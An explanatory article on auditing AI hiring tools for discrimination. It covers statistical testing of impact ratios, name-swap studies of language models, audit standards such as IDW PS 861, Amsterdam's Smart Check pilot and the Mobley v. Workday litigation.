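Even complete group data can mislead an auditor if it combines decisions from different employers. Providers often pool employers' data because each has too few applicants for a reliable figure. Suppose a hiring tool is used by two employers. The first selected 100 of 500 applicants from group A and 10 of 200 from group B, so the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's was 0.25. The second selected 300 of 500 and 90 of 200, a ratio of 0.75. The pooled ratio is 0.625, which is wrong for both employers. For pooled data, He and colleagues recommend reporting both the overall figure and an average that weights employers equally. Here that average would be 0.5, and an applicant to the first employer would still learn little from it about her chances. The report should give separate results for each employer that has enough applicants.

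Zaccour and colleagues observe that auditors mostly get data on the audited organisation's terms, and their simulations show how this can distort results. When the true difference between two groups was seven percentage points, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500. If the auditor ran the model on data that lacked an important input, large disparities looked smaller than they were, and an auditor without a full list of inputs might never notice the omission. An organisation can cause these distortions unintentionally, since removing columns and sharing small samples are ordinary ways of protecting privacy.

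The tool may change between being tested and being used. A provider might have version 4.1 audited in March and release version 4.2 in April. If the tool relies on another company's language model, that company may update the model even when the provider releases nothing new. The auditor's conclusion applies to the version they tested and may not hold for the next one.

Finally, many hiring tools produce scores and leave the employer to decide how high a score must be. Suppose three employers receive identical applicants and scores:

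| Employer's cut-off | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 700 of 1,000 | 240 of 400 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 400 | 0.625 |
| 75 | 200 of 1,000 | 30 of 400 | 0.375 |

The provider could truthfully report the first result, and an employer with a stricter cut-off could buy the tool because of it. An auditor hired by the provider can test a range of cut-offs, but only an employer's records show which cut-off it used and whether recruiters followed the scores.

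### What to demand in writing

Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor may accept an engagement only if they expect to be able to obtain the evidence it requires. Before accepting, they should have the client's written agreement on these points:

1. The client states its legal basis for using data on each characteristic and each country. In the EU, it also explains why the data are strictly necessary and whether the auditor may see individual records.
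2. The client says how it learned each person's group: from the person, by inference or from an intermediary. It supplies the wording and timing of any survey, with response rates for selected and rejected applicants.
3. If the client inferred people's groups, it provides the method's error rates for each group in a comparable population.
4. The client gives access to every application in the period, and the auditor chooses any sample. The auditor can compare the total with a separate record, such as invoices or server logs.
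5. The client lists all the tool's inputs and identifies any that it removed or altered in the audit data.
6. The client identifies the version tested, the versions in use during the period and any outside models they rely on. It agrees to report later changes.
7. The provider obtains each employer's cut-offs, settings and dates of change, or accepts that the conclusion will not cover employers' decisions.
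8. The report will give results by employer where numbers permit, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the range of results they make possible.
9. The parties agree which records the auditor may keep as evidence after the client deletes the sensitive data.
10. If the client withholds any of this, the auditor may say so in the report, narrow the conclusion or withdraw.

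## Testing the system and judging the result

With the client's records, an auditor can calculate the hiring tool's impact ratio in a few minutes. If the claim concerns only last year's 1,400 applicants and the records are complete, the ratio is 0.625, with no sampling error. But buyers usually want to know how the tool will treat future applicants. For that purpose the 1,400 are a sample, and another year's applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio even if the tool had not changed.

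### Three gaps and what each one proves

The usual test supposes that the tool selects both groups at the same underlying rate, and asks how often chance would then produce a gap as large as the observed one. Pooling the groups gives a common rate of 500 ÷ 1,400, or 35.7%. The test statistic, z, is the gap divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples:

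z = (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ √[0.357 × 0.643 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)] = 0.15 ÷ 0.0283 ≈ 5.3

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a z of 5.3 less than one time in a million.

A confidence interval tells the auditor more, because it gives the range of ratios that fit the data. For a ratio R between selection rates p_A and p_B, in groups of n_A and n_B people, an approximate 95% interval runs between

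R × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − p_A)/(n_A × p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B × p_B)])

The table applies both calculations to group B and to two other invented cases.

| Case | Selection rates | Ratio | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 25% of 400, against 40% of 1,000 | 0.625 | 0.52 to 0.75 | 5.3 |
| A small group | 30% of 20, against 40% of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.38 to 1.47 | 0.9 |
| Two very large groups | 38% of 50,000, against 40% of 50,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 6.5 |

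Group B's case is easy. The whole interval lies below 0.8, so the tool misses the four-fifths threshold by more than chance can explain.

The small group also misses the threshold, but its interval runs from a severe disadvantage to a large advantage. The tool selected 6 of the 20 people, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.875, enough to pass. Even if the tool's true selection rate were 40% for everybody, a group of 20 would fall below four-fifths about one time in four. The significance test is no more reliable. If the tool selected only 25% of this group in the long run, as it does with group B, the test would miss the problem about three times in four.

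With 50,000 people in each group, the gap is only two percentage points, yet z is 6.5, higher than it was for group B. The tool has almost certainly selected one group at a lower rate, and the difference amounts to 1,000 people. But z does not show whether a two-point gap is too large. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from this distinction between detectable and unacceptable disparities. It objects that many existing tests use zero disparity as the benchmark, and proposes testing whether the disparity falls outside a stated tolerance.

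### Showing that a gap is small enough

An auditor working from a sample can show that the gap between two selection rates is smaller than a tolerance someone has chosen, but not that the rates are exactly equal, because every confidence interval has some width. Showing that a gap is small usually takes far more data than finding a large one.

Suppose the tolerance is a ratio of 0.8 and a tool's true ratio is 0.9, with selection rates of 40% and 36%. The auditor wants one-sided 95% confidence that the ratio exceeds 0.8, and an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of reaching that conclusion when it is true. The number of people needed in each group is

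n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(1 − 0.40)/0.40 + (1 − 0.36)/0.36] ÷ [ln(0.9/0.8)]² ≈ 1,460

The figure 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 0.842 from the 80% power. The denominator matters most. It measures the distance between the truth and the tolerance, and as that distance shrinks the required sample grows very quickly:

| True ratio | People needed in each group to show that it exceeds 0.8 |
|---|---|
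| 1.00 | 370 |
| 0.95 | 660 |
| 0.90 | 1,460 |
| 0.85 | 5,790 |

By comparison, showing that a true ratio of 0.625 is below 1 would take about 130 people in each group, at the same confidence and power. In the running example, with 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, a tool's true ratio would have to be about 0.96 or higher for an auditor to have an 80% chance of confirming that it meets the threshold. If the true ratio were 0.9, the tool would meet the threshold, but the auditor probably couldn't confirm it.

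Some methods avoid this difficulty by lowering the standard. One procedure in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) verifies fairness by checking whether the confidence interval for the disparity includes zero. The group of 20 would pass that check easily. A client could improve its chances of passing by supplying fewer records, since that widens the interval.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reverses the burden of proof. A model passes only if the entire interval fits inside the tolerance band. Otherwise the verdict is "Insufficient Information", whether the model is unfair or the data are too few. Separating those two reasons would help in a hiring audit. The auditor can report a breach of the tolerance for Group B, whose interval lies wholly below 0.8, but can report only that the data are inconclusive for the small group, whose interval straddles 0.8.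 The pricing study also estimates the necessary sample size from a pilot or earlier audits. An auditor who does this before accepting the work can tell the client if there are too few data to confirm that the model is within tolerance.

### Many groups at once

An audit by sex and ethnic origin might cover two sexes and seven ethnic categories, or 14 combinations. If the tool treats all of them alike and the auditor runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, about 51%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of about 0.36%, which raises the z-score needed from 1.96 to 2.91 and makes real disparities in small groups harder to detect.

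Confirming that all 14 groups are within tolerance is harder still. If an acceptable tool has an 80% chance of passing for each group, and the results are independent, its chance of passing for all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

The impact ratio is also hard to interpret because it compares each group with whichever group had the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of every group in the long run and is tested on 14 groups of 50 people, the highest observed rate will typically be about 52% and the lowest about 28% by chance alone, so the worst ratio will be around 0.54. An auditor could mistake this ratio for evidence of discrimination when it mostly reflects the small size of the groups.

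Dropping the combinations is not a safe way out, since a tool can treat each sex and each ethnic group equally on average while treating their combinations very differently:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group X | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Ethnic group Y | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Both ethnic groups | 40% | 40% | 40% |

These figures assume equal numbers in all four cells. Separate audits by sex and by ethnic origin would both give a ratio of 1, although women in group X are selected at 0.6 times the rate of women in group Y. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes testing such combinations with a standard large-sample test where there are enough people and a Bayesian method where there are few. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible disparities that reflects the uncertainty from observing so few people. For a group of 20, that range will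 often include almost any disparity.

### A threshold set in one place and used in another

All the examples so far have used one tolerance everywhere. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a regulator does this for decisions that depend on where people live, such as lending. Results may cluster geographically for legitimate reasons, such as local labour markets. In any one city, those clusters will overlap somewhat, by chance, with the areas where a protected group lives, and an audit can mistake the overlap for discrimination.

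Their measure compares pairs of people with similar merit, after removing the part of each person's recorded merit that location explains. For every place it estimates π, the probability that a resident belongs to the protected group. The disparity is

T = Σ w_ij × |π_i − π_j| × Δ_ij ÷ Σ w_ij

where w_ij is larger for people with more similar merit. Δ_ij is 1 if the person in the area with the higher π received the bad outcome and the other person did not, and 0 otherwise. Chance produces some pairs of that kind even under a fair system, so a fair system scores above zero. How far above depends on who lives where.

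The audit protocol has six steps:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare which features make people comparable | The regulator, with experts and the people affected |
| 2 | Declare a "fair world", including how much geographical variation is legitimate | The regulator |
| 3 | Model the group's geography and the effect of location on merit, without using the outcomes | The auditor |
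| 4 | Calculate the disparity together with its uncertainty | The auditor |
| 5 | Simulate the fair world in the audited population and compare the real result with it | The auditor |
| 6 | Report the verdict, the declarations and the limits | The auditor |

Steps 1 and 2 are value judgements, and Jafta and colleagues want them made before anyone examines the outcomes. More data cannot settle them, because a harmless regional pattern and an unjust one can look the same statistically.

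The tests of the protocol used simulated cities of 800 residents each, because nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair. The protected group was concentrated in some areas. In some cities the system was fair, and in others it gave people in areas with a higher π a greater chance of a bad outcome. Most of the comparisons used 500 cities of each kind. Some audits used the true values for merit and the group's geography, while others estimated them from the data, as a real auditor would have to.

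| How the audit judged a city | Merit and geography | Fair cities wrongly flagged | Unfair cities detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a fair world in which only merit matters | True values | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Against a threshold from cities without harmless clusters | True values | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Against the same kind of threshold | Estimated | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Against a fair world fitted to that city | True values | 6.2% | 43.8% |
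| Against a fair world fitted to that city | Estimated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

All these cities contained harmless clusters, and the target for false alarms was 5%. The borrowed threshold had worked in the cities it came from, but here it flagged far more than 5% of fair cities. Harmless clustering hardly changed the average score of a fair system, but it made scores vary much more between fair cities. Larger samples did not solve the problem. With true values supplied and 1,600 residents in each city, the borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities.

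In one of the cities, a fair system scored 0.0468, which was above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but a score that a fair system there could easily get. In another, an unfair system scored 0.0405, which was below the borrowed threshold but above the 0.0396 that a fair system there would rarely exceed. Jafta and colleagues' local calibration classified both systems correctly, whereas a regulator using the borrowed threshold in both cities would have misclassified them.

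The drawback of calibration is that it depends heavily on step 2. When the regulator declared that fairly broad regional differences were legitimate, the audit detected 46.6% of unfair cities, given the true values. When the regulator allowed for finer local variation, detection fell to 14.6%. A client who could influence that declaration after seeing the results could remove most of the findings.

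A clean result from the realistic audit should barely change an auditor's view of a system. The audit detects 22.4% of unfair systems and so clears the other 77.6%, while clearing 96.6% of fair ones. If half of the systems an auditor meets are unfair to the degree simulated, a clean result lowers the chance that a system is unfair only from 50% to about 45%, since 0.776 ÷ (0.776 + 0.966) is 0.445. A flag raises it to about 87%. Jafta and colleagues call a failure to find disparity "weak evidence of fairness". Their rates come from small simulated cities and one level of unfairness, so a larger audit of a more blatantly unfair system might do much better. The calculation is still worth repeating for any audit with a measured detection rate.

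It is less clear how far this applies to the hiring tool. An impact ratio has the same fair value, 1, in every city, so the problem with T does not arise. The tolerance has a different weakness, because an evenly treated group of 20 breaches the 0.8 threshold a quarter of the time and a group of 400 almost never does. The same threshold is therefore a very different test for a small employer than for a large one. If the tool also scores commuting distance or local work experience, auditors must again decide which geographical differences are legitimate.

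### Changing only the name

Selection rates come from real applicants, who differ in many ways besides their group. In a name-swap test, the auditor removes those differences by submitting two applications that are identical except for the names, which are associated with different groups, and checks whether the tool treats them differently. The test needs no data on real applicants' ethnicity, which makes it attractive in countries where employers don't hold that data.

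Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to test 14 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 American entry-level job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

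Only the pairs that receive different answers say anything about bias. If b is the number in which the white-named candidate alone got a "yes", and c the number in which the Black-named candidate alone did, McNemar's test uses

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, had b = 953 and c = 443. The gap was 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, and χ² was about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Similarly, the 2023 model favoured men, and most later models favoured women. After a Bonferroni correction for 14 models, two of the smaller racial gaps were no longer significant.

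An auditor therefore cannot assume which way a model is biased, or rely on a result for its predecessor. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in how companies train models to behave, a plausible explanation that they did not test. They also switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, so a product that lets the same model reason before answering may behave differently.

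The text around a candidate's name can matter as much as the name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in tests with less context, but they no longer did. The auditor should test with the client's actual instructions and job advertisements.

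A test of one output may also miss bias in another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five language models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that varied sex and ethnic group but kept the work history, education and skills the same. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. The lists of recommended jobs differed only slightly by sex. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, so a tool built on such a model might invite more women to interview but offer them lower salaries. This comparison is loose because the studies used different materials. Keita and colleagues also described the men and women in different words, such as "technical" and "understanding", and those words accounted for a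 good part of the salary gap.

McNemar's test can also miss discrimination, because it tests only the difference between b and c. A model that favours the white name in 500 pairs and the Black name in another 500 shows no gap, even though 1,000 outcomes depended on the name. Something like this may happen when one model summarises résumés for another to judge. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries and found that names hardly affected the facts reported but did affect the evaluative language, mainly in extreme cases. In its hiring simulation, the result was instability in both directions, which the paper warns conventional audits might miss. The auditor should report b + c as well as the gap, and submit some identical applications twice to see how much of the disagreement is noise.

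The largest omission of a name-swap test is indirect discrimination. If the hiring tool marks down career gaps, it marks them down equally under both names. The tool could give identical answers to every pair in the test and still select 40% of group A's real applicants and 25% of group B's. The test checks only for direct discrimination by name and similar signals, so passing it does not prove that the tool does not discriminate.

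### Looking for a less discriminatory version

When a real gap remains, the next question is whether the provider could have used an equally effective tool with a smaller gap. The answer can decide a case in both American and European courts.

For software, such an alternative often exists. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals, which is called *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that with some effort a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than its first one, unless the first happened to be the best. Finding the *least* discriminatory model is much harder.

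In the hiring example, the tool makes the right decision about 340 of group B's 400 applicants, selecting 80 who are qualified and 20 who are not. An alternative tool might select 90 who are qualified and 30 who are not. It would also be right about 340 people, because it would reject ten fewer qualified applicants but accept ten more unqualified ones. If nothing changed for group A, the impact ratio would rise from 0.625 to 0.75. The employer could still object that 75% of the people selected from group B would be qualified, down from 80%. Whether the two versions are "equally effective" depends on which kind of mistake is worse for the employer, but accuracy counts both kinds equally.

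*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) examines the limits of the idea. A model that looks less discriminatory on the data used to find it may not be less discriminatory for other applicants. This is the multiple-comparisons problem again. A provider who trains 100 versions and keeps the one with the best ratio has partly selected for luck, so the auditor should check that version on applications not used in the search.

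Rejected applicants rarely have the computing power, training data or access to run such a search. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to show that a better version of the model exists without building it. For each possible gap between the groups' selection rates, they consider the lowest prediction error that any model of a given size can achieve. Plotting these errors against the gaps gives a curve called the *Pareto frontier*. If the disputed model lies well away from the curve, its owner could have reduced the gap without losing accuracy.

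Tracing the curve for a large model directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the curve and how it moves as models and datasets grow. A claimant would train small models with varying pressure to equalise selection rates, fit the formula to the results, and extrapolate to the size of the disputed model. The owner would have to provide test data, a small sample of the training data, the model's size and the amount of data used to train it, but not the model itself.

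The formula has seven unknown constants, so in principle seven small models are enough, but the experiments used 100 settings with three training runs for each. They also used only synthetic data, varied the size of the models but not of the dataset, and found that several sets of constants fitted the same results. Nobody should expect a court to accept an extrapolation from seven models yet. Cen and colleagues say they cannot predict how courts would treat such evidence, but suggest that it might at least persuade a judge to order fuller access. If the client cooperates, a direct search is simpler. The auditor can ask which alternatives the provider tried, how it compared them and why it rejected those with smaller gaps.

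### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Even a thorough test shows only how the system behaves under test conditions. Amsterdam learned this with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so a mistaken flag harmed the applicant. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, later obtained the model and had the city run tests on its confidential data.

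The city took more care than most. It left out sex, nationality and age, chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and consulted outside experts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Deloitte was among those that approved the project, while a council representing benefit recipients wanted it stopped.

The city measured fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. In a trial on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, this share was about 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for those with Western ones. The city then retrained the model, reweighting past cases by nationality and outcome, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly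 vanished. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse than before, which the headline measure did not show.

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on live applications for about three months. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but was not noticeably better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

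Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data had been labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients, so the model's cut-off was probably too low for real use. That explains the excess of flags but not the reversal between groups. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, because the pilot was so short, and some may be due to the labels, which depended on officials' judgement that the city admitted was subjective. The city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had replaced their first screening during the pilot.

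Amsterdam at least kept measuring after launch, which is how it discovered the problem. A provider of hiring software would need to measure again whenever it releases a new version, an employer changes the cut-off, or a different mix of people starts to apply. But twelve monthly tests at the 5% level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monthly samples are also small. If group B's 400 applications arrive evenly, there are about 33 a month, and at that size even the original ratio of 0.625 has an interval of roughly 0.33 to 1.19. The provider therefore has to specify in its monitoring plan, in advance, how many months of data it will combine and how large a change will trigger a new audit.

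Old results also remain published. The city's entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register was last changed in September 2025 and lists Smart Check as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and does not mention what happened in the pilot.

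## Wording a conclusion the auditor can stand behind

After testing, the auditor has to summarize the findings in a few sentences that employers will quote and lawyers may challenge. The evidence usually supports a narrower conclusion than "this hiring tool does not discriminate," which is what the provider would like the auditor to write.

### Four conclusions, from weakest to strongest

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Who can rely on it | What it leaves unconfirmed |
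|---|---|---|---|
| Report of agreed procedures, with no opinion: "Dividing 25% by 40% gives 0.625" | The client's records and an exact list of steps | The parties who chose the steps | Whether the records are complete, and whether 0.625 is acceptable |
| Opinion on controls: "The provider checked every release for group differences" | Written rules, and proof that staff followed them | Buyers who understand the provider's process | How the tool treats any group |
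| Opinion on a measure: "The impact ratio was below the limit of 0.8" | Complete decisions, reliable group data, a fixed version and a fixed limit | Buyers whose question matches the measure | Other measures, groups, employers and periods, and whether a gap is justified |
| Opinion that the tool does not discriminate | All of the above for every characteristic, job and employer, plus a ruling on justification | Nobody, because no auditor could support it | Nothing, if it were true |

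In a report of agreed procedures, the client chooses the steps, the auditor carries them out, and readers decide what the findings mean. This suits an employer that has its own lawyers and only wants someone reliable to do the counting. A job applicant reading the report would not know why the client chose those steps and left out others.

For an opinion on controls, the auditor checks whether the provider's rules are well designed and whether staff followed them. Suppose the provider requires a named manager to see a new version's impact ratios before its release. The auditor picks several of the year's releases and looks for the test results and the manager's dated decision. But if the rule blocks only versions with a ratio below 0.6, the provider can still sell the hiring tool with a ratio of 0.625, and the auditor can truthfully report that the control worked all year.

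For an opinion on a tool's measured results, an AI auditor can borrow the four standard forms that financial auditors use. An *unmodified* opinion means the subject meets the criteria. A *qualified* opinion means it meets them except in a stated respect, and an *adverse* opinion means it does not meet them. With a *disclaimer*, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why. Against a limit of 0.8, the hiring tool would get an adverse opinion. The auditor would have to disclaim if so many applicants had not stated their group that the ratio could be above or below 0.8. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* points out that AI auditing has no widely accepted set of outcomes like this, so readers may not know what to do with even a simple pass or fail.

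### Why justification is for the courts

Saying that the tool does not discriminate implies that there is a good enough reason for any disadvantage it causes. An auditor can test whether the tool's scores predict job performance. But two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether that benefit justifies 60 fewer selections from group B, because they may weigh the benefit and the disadvantage differently.

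Unlike an auditor, a court hears from the rejected applicant as well as the employer, can order either side to hand over documents, and makes a decision that binds them both. The provider's auditor normally hears only from the provider. A lawyer's advice on how a court would decide is a prediction.

Even a favourable judgment would not give the provider general assurance that its tool is non-discriminatory. An employer wins because a particular claimant did not make out her case or because the employer justified a particular practice. If a hospital justifies using the tool to choose nurses, that does not show that a warehouse could justify using it, and the hospital's own justification could fail if a less harmful tool comes on the market next year.

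Financial auditors often deal with unsettled legal questions. When a company is being sued, it has to estimate its probable loss, and the auditor has to accept or reject the estimate. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company made the estimate properly under the accounting rules, not on who will win. An AI auditor could similarly conclude that the employer has documented its aim, its evidence that the tool serves that aim, and the alternatives it rejected. That would be useful to a buyer, but a tribunal could still find the disadvantage unjustified.

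### The criterion audit

The same 2024 *Framework* sets out one of the few complete methods for reaching a formal conclusion. Its authors worked for BABL AI, a company that had been selling audits of this kind since 2022. They call the method a *criterion audit*: an independent outsider checks whether a system meets a list of conditions derived from a law or another published framework. The system must meet all of them. The audit has five steps:

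1. The auditor learns how the tool works and what bias testing it has undergone, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The provider submits documents for each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more where necessary, and forms an initial opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat the bias calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report stating whether the tool met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The provider may first check the draft for factual errors.
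5. The tool receives a certificate that states the outcome.

The *Framework* divides the criteria for New York City's law into disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. Under the disparate impact criteria, the provider must define the tool, the data, the groups and what counts as being selected, and justify its choices. It must also disclose every setting that an employer can change and that affects who gets selected, and report the impact ratios with their uncertainty. The criteria specify the z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small numbers, for smaller samples.

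The governance criteria require a person or committee to be responsible for the risk of bias, to have influence over product changes, and to have held this role before the audit began. In the risk assessment, the provider must consider how bias could arise and how it would affect different people. Findings from each of the three parts can affect how the auditor evaluates the others. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio accounts for this.

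None of these criteria sets a minimum ratio. If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the provider must show "justification for why the disfavored group is disadvantaged". The hiring tool could therefore pass at 0.625 if the auditor accepted the explanation and the rest of the paperwork was in order. A pass mainly confirms that the provider measured the gap competently and has people in charge of it, but readers could easily take it to mean that the gap is small.

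BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the British government's website, gives the possible results as "Pass", "Minor Remediations" and "Fail". It lists lower liability for the auditor as an advantage of the method, but also states that companies can still lie or alter test results without the auditor noticing.

The criteria are partly out of date because they take their racial categories from the Labor Department's version of the Uniform Guidelines, which the department has rescinded. An auditor who uses the criteria today has to choose another source for the categories and name it.

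### The German standard IDW PS 861

In March 2023, the German auditors' professional institute, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), issued IDW PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems. Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024) explains that audits under this standard follow ISAE 3000. The criteria cover ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The company's legal representatives describe the AI system, and the auditor's work centres on that description.

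Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025) describes the five components into which the standard divides an AI system: governance, compliance and monitoring; data; algorithms and models; the application; and IT infrastructure. Ethical and legal requirements come up in most of them, and the company has to consider both when it sets the system's objectives, chooses data and buys software. Fairness and non-discrimination appear under algorithms and models, as principles for the development process.

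Neither of these accounts mentions a fairness measure or a limit, so much probably depends on what the company puts in its description. A company could describe its tool in terms that suit the company, so a buyer who receives a PS 861 report should read the description before the opinion.

The standard appears to be unchanged. Rödl & Partner still cited the March 2023 version in June 2025. Alkan (2026), a survey of European practice that ACCA published in August, names PS 861 as the German standard and mentions no revision.

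### Why firms hesitate

Auditors may be reluctant to take on this work. In 2023, the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives pointed to a mismatch between what auditors can charge and what they might have to pay if they are wrong. To invent some figures, suppose an auditor charges £60,000 to examine the hiring tool and wrongly clears it. If the 60 applicants from group B who lost out each won £15,000 from their employers, the bill would be £900,000, or 15 times the fee, and the employers might try to recover it from the auditor.

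English law limits who could bring such a claim. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the audited accounts when buying its shares. A rejected applicant who sued the auditor would probably fail too. An employer named in the report as an intended user would have a better chance, which is one reason auditors are careful about whom they name.

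The large firms take the risk seriously. Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in the UK, told the Financial Times that the firm was "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance of an AI model (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). Morgan cited the potential liabilities and said that models that continue to take in data will not always respond to the same situation in the same way.

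Staffing is another obstacle. The Tokyo institute says an AI auditor has to know auditing, the client's industry, IT, machine learning, ethics and law, among other things, and doubts that any one person knows them all. A team with all this knowledge will be expensive, which makes it even harder for the fee to cover the risk. According to the *Framework*, AI auditors mostly learned on the job and had little training in how to decide borderline cases.

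Some of the evidence may also belong to companies the auditor has no contract with. A hiring tool might use another company's language model, free software libraries, and training data that contractors labelled. The Tokyo institute thinks a vendor should be part of the audit if it runs the important controls. But it notes that vendors may subcontract, and that perhaps no one has agreed to pay for auditing them. An auditor who cannot get evidence from a supplier has to say so and narrow the conclusion.

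The last difficulty is independence, because a firm that has advised a provider on reducing bias has a motive to find that its advice worked. German audit firm PKF Fasselt's *Quality assurance of AI systems* both offers clients support based on PS 861 and describes the firm as a neutral party. BABL AI gives prospective clients guidance if they are not yet ready for an audit. Explaining what the criteria require is harmless enough, but an auditor that helped a client meet them would then be checking its own work.

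Clients can also shop around for an easier audit. The *Framework* warns that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win business, and that an auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing clients to one who does not. BABL AI competes in this market and would gain from stricter rules for its rivals, but accountants know the same problem well from company audits.

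### What the four largest firms offer

In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC were still preparing their assurance services. According to Kissin, PwC's British firm was already testing particular tools for clients, for instance by checking whether chatbots answered accurately and looking for bias. PwC now offers an independent view on fairness, which goes further than most firms' offers, but such a view may be advice rather than an assurance opinion.

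KPMG announced its AI assurance services in September 2025. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that they include hands-on statistical testing of models and formal attestation. The attestation is against established frameworks such as SOC, FedRAMP and HITRUST, which deal mainly with security and related controls. KPMG's AI audits in Germany include bias analyses and draw on PS 861, according to E3 Magazine. A brochure from EY in Germany (2026) offers an assessment that follows IDW PS 980, a standard for auditing compliance systems, and lists fairness among the topics to cover.

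The services described are tests for bias, reviews of controls, and attestation against standards written for other purposes. None includes a formal opinion that a system does not discriminate. Alkan, writing more than a year after Kissin, describes the market as moving from diagnostics and governance reviews towards attestation and certification "in time".

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the value of an audit in court

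A closely watched lawsuit over hiring software suggests how useful an audit would be to either side. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its tools and getting none. Workday denies wrongdoing. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but has let the disparate impact claims continue.

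On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-test data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given it to a regulator. Workday had published a fact sheet stating that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

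A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from applicants who sue. An assurance report would be hard to protect in this way, because it is meant to convince outsiders. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm Duane Morris advises employers, recommend putting bias testing under lawyers' direction. A company that follows this advice would have to disclose the tests to use them in its defence, since courts do not generally let a party rely on privileged results while keeping them from the other side.

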